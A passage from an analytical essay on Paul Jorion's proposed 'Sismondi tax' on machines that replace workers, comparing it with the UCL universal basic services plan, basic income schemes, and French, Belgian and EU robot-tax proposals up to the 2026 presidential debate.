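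It also applies to free provision. If the state made housing free by paying private landlords, tenants would have no reason to care what the rent was, so the state alone would have to hold it down. Building public housing avoids this because it adds to the supply. Bus companies and internet providers could also overcharge a government that had promised everyone free service, although a government buying for millions of people can bargain harder than they could individually.

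Employers might gain too. If food and rent cost nothing, people can live on less pay, so firms may offer less. Cash payments could have much the same effect, which the British study Jorion seems to have had in mind counts as an advantage.

### What the British study costed

That study is probably the University College London report that introduced "universal basic services". Jorion spoke of a "basic universal service" and named housing, food and local transport, three of the four services that Portes, Reed and Percy (2017), in *Social prosperity for the future*, proposed to add to Britain's free health care, education and legal services. The plan would cost £42.16 billion a year, or 2.3% of GDP:

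| Service | What the plan provides | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1.5 million new social homes, rent-free | £13.0bn |
| Food | 1.8 billion meals for households short of food | £4.0bn |
| Local transport | Free bus travel | £5.2bn |
| Information | Basic mobile phone, home internet, TV licence | £19.9bn |

Portes and colleagues give two figures for a basic income. Paying everyone in the country £73.10 a week, then the rate of unemployment benefit, would cost just under £250 billion a year, about six times as much as the services. *Forget a basic income* (2017), the UCL team's *Prospect* article presenting the plan, uses this comparison. A more modest scheme, with £60 a week for adults over 25, would cost about £140 billion net, or 3.3 times as much as the services. If Jorion is referring to this study, his "three times less" presumably comes from the second figure.

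Neither ratio supports his claim, because the plan does not make housing and food free for everyone. Portes and colleagues acknowledge this. The new homes would house about one British household in eighteen. The meals would go to the 8% of households that struggle to afford food and cover a third of what they eat.

The plan's food budget works out at about £2.22 a meal. At that price, three meals a day for 66 million people would cost about £160 billion a year, nearly four times the cost of the whole package and almost two thirds that of the larger basic income. Rent-free housing for the 17 in 18 households the plan leaves out would add to that, as would clothing, which is on Jorion's list but not in the plan. People would no longer spend their own money on these things, but the same is true of whatever they would buy with a basic income.

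In Prospect, the UCL team gives the example of a care worker who earns £187.50 a week. They calculate that the plan would save him £123.75 a week that he now spends on rent, food, bus fares, and his phone and broadband. But £98.75 of that is rent and food, which he would save only if he got one of the new homes and ate only free meals. Otherwise he would save £25. To fund the plan, the team would lower the amount people can earn tax-free from £11,500 to £4,300 a year. At the basic rate of 20%, that would cost him about £21 a week, leaving him about £4 a week better off.

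The report does make a good case for a narrower claim, that £42.16 billion helps the poorest more as services than as cash shared equally among the population. The cash would come to £12.47 a week per person, while the services are worth an average of £83.23 a week to the poorest tenth of households. Most of that advantage comes from giving the expensive items, homes and meals, to people who lack them. A cash benefit for the same people would also cost far less than a basic income.

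Portes and colleagues also argue that the state could introduce services one at a time, and that free buses and internet access help people to look for work. A review by the Citizen's Income Trust, which promotes basic income, granted that services seem easier to sell politically than cash. But services are no safer from later governments, though Jorion preferred them partly because he thought they would be. The UCL report itself describes how Margaret Thatcher withdrew free milk from young schoolchildren as education secretary, and how charges for prescriptions and school meals rose steeply when she was prime minister. Jorion wants to write the welfare state into the constitution, but a constitution could protect a basic income just as well.

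According to the report, free services would also hold down labour costs. By its reckoning, the full set is worth £126 a week to someone who uses all of them, and such a person could be better off even if wage rates fell by up to 30%. Jorion warned of this kind of wage cut when he rejected basic income.

Jorion would pay for free essentials with the Sismondi tax, but taxing machines on "the same schedule" as workers limits how much new money it can raise. In the earlier example, the tax on the software is the same €72,000 a year that the state used to collect on the four clerks. If the clerks never work again, that money only replaces what already went to pensions and hospitals. If they find other jobs, they pay tax again and the €72,000 is new revenue. The tax could therefore best fund free essentials if work had not disappeared.

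The tax would raise about 3.8% of value added in France, according to a rough calculation. This assumes that pay, including social contributions, makes up 60% of value added, that the state takes 39% of that pay, and that firms automate all of the 16.3% of work that Arquié and co-authors think could soon be at risk. The revenue would be more than the UCL package would cost, relative to the size of the economy, but only the part paid on behalf of workers who had found new jobs would be available for the package. If firms automated only the 3.8% of work at risk now, the tax would raise about 0.9% of value added.

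## Robot taxes in French and Belgian politics

Politicians had begun to discuss robot taxes before *Vers un nouveau monde* came out. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist in the European Parliament, submitted a draft report on legal rules for robots. She proposed that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, "for the purpose of taxation and social security contributions". Companies would have struggled to work out this contribution from their accounts. Project Syndicate's *Robotization without taxation?* describes the public reaction to the proposal as overwhelmingly negative, with Bill Gates as the notable exception.

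A later passage explicitly called for lawmakers to examine a tax on work done by robots, or a fee for each robot, to support and retrain people who had lost their jobs. This purpose is much narrower than providing free essentials for everyone. Initiative communiste, the website of the PRCF, a small communist group separate from the French Communist Party, quoted the passage shortly before the final vote.

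The Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 but rejected the tax. The resolution proposed a definition of a "smart robot", which the Conseil d’orientation des retraites summarised in its 2019 paper. The definition requires, among other features, a physical body, however small, so it would not have covered the software that replaced the four clerks. Even if the resolution had included the tax, it could only have recommended it to the European Commission, and EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state. Jorion's common European approach would face the same obstacle.

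### Hamon's plan to charge all value added

Benoît Hamon, a former education minister on the left of the French Socialist Party, campaigned on the idea in the 2017 presidential election. Digital Watch's *In France, presidential candidate proposes taxation for robots* quotes him, in translation, as saying that when a machine replaces a worker, "the wealth created benefits the shareholders". He therefore proposed charging social contributions on all the value a firm adds, including its profit, instead of on wages alone.

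This was called a robot tax, but it was designed more as a charge on all value added. If contributions are 40% of pay, and pay makes up 60% of value added across the economy, a 24% charge on all value added would raise the same total. The firm with four clerks, which has €160,000 of pay and €200,000 of value added, would owe €48,000 instead of €64,000. If software replaced the clerks and produced the same value added, the firm would still owe €48,000, whereas its contributions under the present system would fall to zero.

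Nobody would have to define a robot or count the workers it replaced, and an online bank that never employed a clerk would pay like any other firm. But a company that runs a hydroelectric dam with few staff would pay more than it does now, even though it has replaced nobody. Hamon also wanted additional revenue, so his rate would have had to be higher than the one in this example.

Hamon linked the tax to a basic income. *Universal basic income and a tax on robots* (Milner, 2017) describes the first stage as a means-tested €600 a month that would also cover 18- to 25-year-olds, whom the existing minimum-income benefit left out. The payment might later rise to €750. According to Initiative communiste, Hamon put the cost of the full scheme at between €300 billion and €450 billion a year. At €750 a month, or €9,000 a year, the higher figure would pay for 50 million people, roughly the adult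 population of France.

Hamon compared the cost to between 15% and 20% of GDP. Even at the higher of the two earlier estimates, 3.8% of value added, the Sismondi tax would cover only about a fifth of that. Hamon also planned to merge France's wealth and property taxes and to fight tax evasion. His rival Manuel Valls attacked the cost, and Milner thought the argument over funding had shut down the wider debate about work for the moment. Hamon won the Socialist nomination but finished fifth in the presidential election.

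### Objections from free-marketeers and communists

In *The Robot Tax*, written for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, Burleigh (2017) argued that the tax would punish innovation because of an unproven fear. She cited research showing that the share of the United States working population in routine jobs fell from 40.5% in 1979 to 31.2% in 2014. Automation was only one cause, along with outsourcing, a better-educated workforce and changes in social policy. She also pointed to Bavaria, which had many robots and only 2.6% unemployment.

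Bavaria is weak evidence for the general case, because a region that exports cars can gain jobs from robots while its competitors elsewhere lose them. The American figures, though, are evidence against attributing every lost routine job to a machine. For people who lose out, Burleigh suggested looking at Milton Friedman's negative income tax, under which the state pays households whose income falls below a threshold. If the threshold is $10,000 and the rate 25%, a household that earns $8,000 receives $500. But these payments are public spending, so they do not help a government whose revenue from wages is shrinking.

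Initiative communiste criticised the tax from the left, arguing that only human labour creates surplus value, the part of a product's value that the owner keeps after paying the workers. On this view, a robot earns its owner a profit only while competing firms still employ people. Once every firm has the robot, the product's price falls towards zero, leaving nothing to tax.

Part of this argument holds without the Marxist theory. Suppose the firm with the billing software has ten competitors that all buy similar software. Competition may push prices down until the firm's value added falls from €200,000 to €80,000. At Jorion's 45%, the tax on value added would fall from €90,000 to €36,000. Customers would save money through the lower prices, and the state could recover some of it when they spent their savings. Where patents or market power keep competitors out, prices need not fall and the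 tax base is preserved. The objection is therefore stronger against taxing ordinary office software than against taxing a dominant AI company.

The group also objected that the tax left the machines privately owned, and it preferred shorter working hours, as Sismondi had. It expected employers to treat a basic income as a reason not to raise wages, and Jorion made nearly the same complaint.

### Jorion, Hamon and Solidaris

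Hamon's plan and *Vers un nouveau monde* date from the same year and start from the same complaint about who profits when machines replace workers, but this does not make Jorion the source. Delvaux had already raised the idea, and French governments had considered moving employers' contributions onto value added long before, including under President Jacques Chirac in 2006. Milner named Thomas Piketty among the economists who defended Hamon's basic income, but neither she, Burleigh nor Initiative communiste mentioned Jorion. Jorion and Hamon also disagreed about how to spend the money. Hamon wanted to pay it out in cash, which Jorion expected landlords and employers to capture.

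Jorion's documented political support is Belgian and cautious. Jean-Pascal Labille and Michel Jadot of Solidaris, the socialist health insurer that published the book with him, wrote its preface. They invited readers to debate his ideas without adopting all of them.

Belgian health insurers such as Solidaris administer the compulsory public scheme, which is partly funded by contributions from wages, so they have a practical reason to seek other funding if wages shrink. But that is a reason to support almost any broader tax base, including Hamon's, and it does not require a separate tax on machines. The preface also commits only its two signatories to a debate. It is not evidence of wider political support for the Sismondi tax, because it does not establish where the Belgian Socialist Party, the Flemish parties, the unions or the employers stood.

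### The pensions council's doubts

In France, the secretariat of the Conseil d'orientation des retraites examined robot taxes in an October 2019 working paper that did not represent the council's official position. No country had adopted such a tax by then. The secretariat offered a way to avoid taxing a machine's earnings twice, a problem that Jorion ignores. A firm could deduct the machine's imputed wage from its profit, as it deducts real wages, but would no longer deduct the cost of the machine as it wears out.

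In the running example, the firm would pay €72,000 on the imputed wages of €160,000 and then profit tax on the remaining €40,000, as it did when it employed the clerks. Without the tax, software that does the clerks' work saves the firm money if it costs less than €160,000 a year. The tax would lower that threshold to €88,000, which is what the clerks took home, so the firm would no longer replace them with a program costing €100,000.

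The secretariat also noticed an oddity in charging social contributions on robots, as the Spanish union UGT had proposed. Robots don't fall ill, have accidents at work or grow old, so by strict insurance logic their contributions should fund only unemployment benefits. Jorion can avoid this difficulty because he justifies the tax by everyone's share in technical progress rather than by the risks a machine faces.

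On balance the secretariat was sceptical. Firms that automate tend to grow and pay more tax on their profits, and countries with many robots do not have the lowest employment. Germany had 338 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2018, against 154 in France. The secretariat's more serious objection was that capital can move abroad, in which case the workers who stay behind may bear the tax through lower wages. It concluded that the case for the tax rested on the fragile assumption that machines and people are perfect substitutes, and mostly left out foreign trade. Software that can replace a person completely makes that assumption less fragile than it was in 2019, but it is also easier to move abroad than a factory robot.

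### One per cent of what a robot produces

Five years later, 36 left-wing and green deputies in the National Assembly drafted a robot tax as an amendment to the 2025 budget. Their leader on the issue was Benjamin Lucas-Lundy of Génération.s, the party that Hamon founded after his defeat. In *Amendement n° I-2712*, Lucas-Lundy, Amirshahi and colleagues (2024) proposed a 1% tax on the value that each robot produces, with the money going mainly to social support and training. The deputies left the definition of a robot to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises the government on decrees.

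The deputies' tax on a robot that produces €200,000 of value added a year would be €2,000. Jorion's tax, at the 45% used earlier, would be €90,000. The deputies' tax would also be smaller than the €3,000 to €11,100 that Costinot and Werning's estimates imply for a robot worth €300,000.

The deputies reduced the tax further by capping it at the minimum wage to avoid discouraging investment, but they did not specify what period the cap covered. The French minimum wage was then about €1,767 a month before deductions. A monthly cap would reduce the €2,000 bill, while an annual cap of about €21,200 would affect only robots that produce more than €2.1 million a year.

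A second amendment, *Amendement n° I-2711* (Lucas-Lundy, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2024), proposed a similar levy on self-checkout tills in food shops as a first step towards a general robot tax. A till is easier to define than a robot, but the levy was 1% of the "gross value" each till produces, which could mean its takings or only what it adds to the shop's output. The levy on a till that handles €600,000 of groceries a year would be €6,000 before the cap if it applied to takings, and far less if it applied to added output.

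The deputies withdrew both amendments before the Assembly discussed them. A year later, Lucas-Lundy, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) proposed the till levy again for the 2026 budget in *Amendement n° I-2753*, with the same rate and cap, and also withdrew it before discussion. The Assembly therefore never voted on any of the three amendments, so we can't tell from them whether a majority would support the tax.

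Other deputies were more tentative. In *Amendement n° II-3085*, Viry, Sanquer and colleagues (2024) asked the government for a report on AI and jobs that would eventually lead to a tax on robots and autonomous machines. The report would also consider charging firms by the volume of data their AI processes or the number of algorithms they use. The number of algorithms is a poor measure, because a programmer can merge ten into one that does the same work.

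### From a tax on AI users to a tax on replacement

Support also came from the right. In January 2024 Christelle D'Intorni, then a deputy for the conservative Républicains, asked the finance ministry whether it would tax every firm that uses any form of AI at 0.1% of its annual turnover. Her question, *Question écrite n° 14670* (D'Intorni, 2024), lapsed in June when the Assembly's term ended. She asked again in March 2025, by then a member of the UDR, a right-wing party allied with Marine Le Pen's Rassemblement National. She cited the public debt and deficit as her reason, not the replacement of workers.

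Such a tax, at 0.1% of turnover, would depend little on how much a firm had automated. A firm with €10 million in sales would owe €10,000 whether it had replaced half its staff with AI or used AI only to check spelling. The tax would also take a larger share of profit from firms with thin margins. It would take 5% of the profit of a supermarket that earns 2% on its sales, but only 0.5% of the profit of a software company with a 20% margin.

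The government refused on 1 April 2025, in its reply to D'Intorni, in *Question écrite n° 4695*. It argued that:

- the tax would undermine a public programme that helps smaller firms to adopt AI;
- it would raise the price of the AI that the state itself buys;
- it would discourage investors just after the president had announced €109 billion of private investment in AI;
- firms already pay VAT on any extra sales that AI brings them, and corporation tax takes those sales into account.

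The point about existing taxes is a fair answer to D'Intorni's question about the deficit, but it does not cover a firm that replaces people without selling more. If the four clerks leave and sales stay the same, the firm owes no extra VAT. The €160,000 saved in wages brings in €40,000 at France's standard corporation tax rate of 25%, compared with €72,000 in tax and contributions on the clerks' pay. Shareholders may pay further tax on their dividends, but the pension and unemployment funds still lose the contributions from the clerks' jobs.

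The tax would add very little to the state's own costs. If a supplier passed on the whole 0.1%, a €1 million contract would cost the state €1,000 more. The argument about investors is harder to judge. A tax this small would rarely stop a project, but investors might reasonably fear that a later government would raise it.

That October D'Intorni proposed a measure much closer to Jorion's tax. The bill, *Proposition de loi relative à l’adaptation du système de cotisations sociales* (D'Intorni, Lelouis and colleagues, 2025), would create a social contribution on robots, AI and other software that replace employees. The amount would depend on the number of jobs a firm had cut because of automation, which an accountant or auditor would certify every year. If the data were insufficient, it would depend on the share of value added due to the machines. As a last resort, firms would pay a standard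 amount set for each industry. After a two-year trial from January 2026, the contribution would take full effect in 2028.

The bill's order of methods takes account of how hard measurement is, but the method it puts first is the easiest to escape. A firm that never hired clerks has no cuts to certify. One that dismisses ten people during a slump and buys software in the same year has a strong incentive to blame the slump. The bill protects employees who report in good faith that a machine has replaced people, which would help in some of these cases. It sets no rate, so nobody can calculate what the four clerks' firm would owe.

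D'Intorni's bill also differs from Jorion's plan in how it would spend the money. Pension and unemployment funds would receive 60%, and the other 40% would reduce employers' contributions on human workers, a measure Jorion thinks does little to create jobs. The bill would tax much the same machines as Jorion would, but its text does not refer to him or to Sismondi.

The Assembly sent the bill to its social affairs committee. Six days after filing it, D'Intorni and 26 other deputies, many of them from the Rassemblement National, proposed the same contribution for the 2026 social security budget in *Amendement n° 40* (D'Intorni, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues, 2025). They withdrew the amendment before discussion.

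### The 2027 presidential campaign

Official policy has leaned towards subsidising AI. In *L'entreprise 5.0*, a report for the Senate's delegation on business, Michallet and Garnier (2026) say AI's effect on jobs is disputed and recommend keeping existing tax credits for research and innovation. In their summary, they also call for large-scale training and propose no tax on AI.

The finance minister, Roland Lescure, has gone further and rejected a robot tax outright. In *Les États dans les starting-blocks pour taxer l'IA*, an article in the free-market journal Contrepoints, Carbon (2026) quotes him telling the Senate that he was "absolutely convinced" robots should not be taxed, because France could not compete internationally that way. By then, politicians elsewhere were moving the other way. In October 2026 the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for a tax on the very high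 turnover that AI generates. Pasquale Tridico, who chairs the European Parliament's tax subcommittee, also raised the possibility of an AI tax. If Germany taxed AI too, Lescure's argument about competition would be weaker within Europe, though not against the United States or China.

Carbon's objection to such taxes is that workers would inevitably pay for them. The pensions council's secretariat made this argument more carefully, saying that whether workers pay depends on how easily capital can leave and how much bargaining power workers have. Wildberger's tax on AI companies' sales might also have different effects from a tax on the firms that use AI. The sales take place in Germany regardless of where the supplier keeps its servers, so the supplier could not avoid the tax by moving them, although it could raise its prices.

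The disagreement reached the presidential campaign on 4 December 2026, when five candidates debated AI on the news channel BFMTV. All of them wanted France to develop "sovereign" AI, but they disagreed about taxing it (Loupia, 2026, *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*). Raphaël Glucksmann, the candidate of the Socialist Party and his own party, Place publique, wanted to extend the funding of the welfare state "to AI, to robots, to whatever creates surplus value", according to LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Taxing "whatever creates surplus value" is closer to Hamon's charge on all value added than to Jorion's tax on machines that replace people.

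On the right, Bruno Retailleau had the most detailed programme. Linternaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie…* (2026) reports that it had 56 pages on AI, while Édouard Philippe and Gabriel Attal each gave the subject a chapter. Retailleau said in the debate that AI could free up nearly 300,000 civil service posts. He would move half of them to front-line work and leave the other 150,000 unfilled as people retired.

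Those 150,000 posts would be a difficult case for the Sismondi tax, which Jorion justifies partly by the replacement of workers in public bodies. The tax gives the state some of the savings a private firm makes by automating. When a ministry automates, the savings are already in the public budget, so taxing its software would only move money between public accounts.
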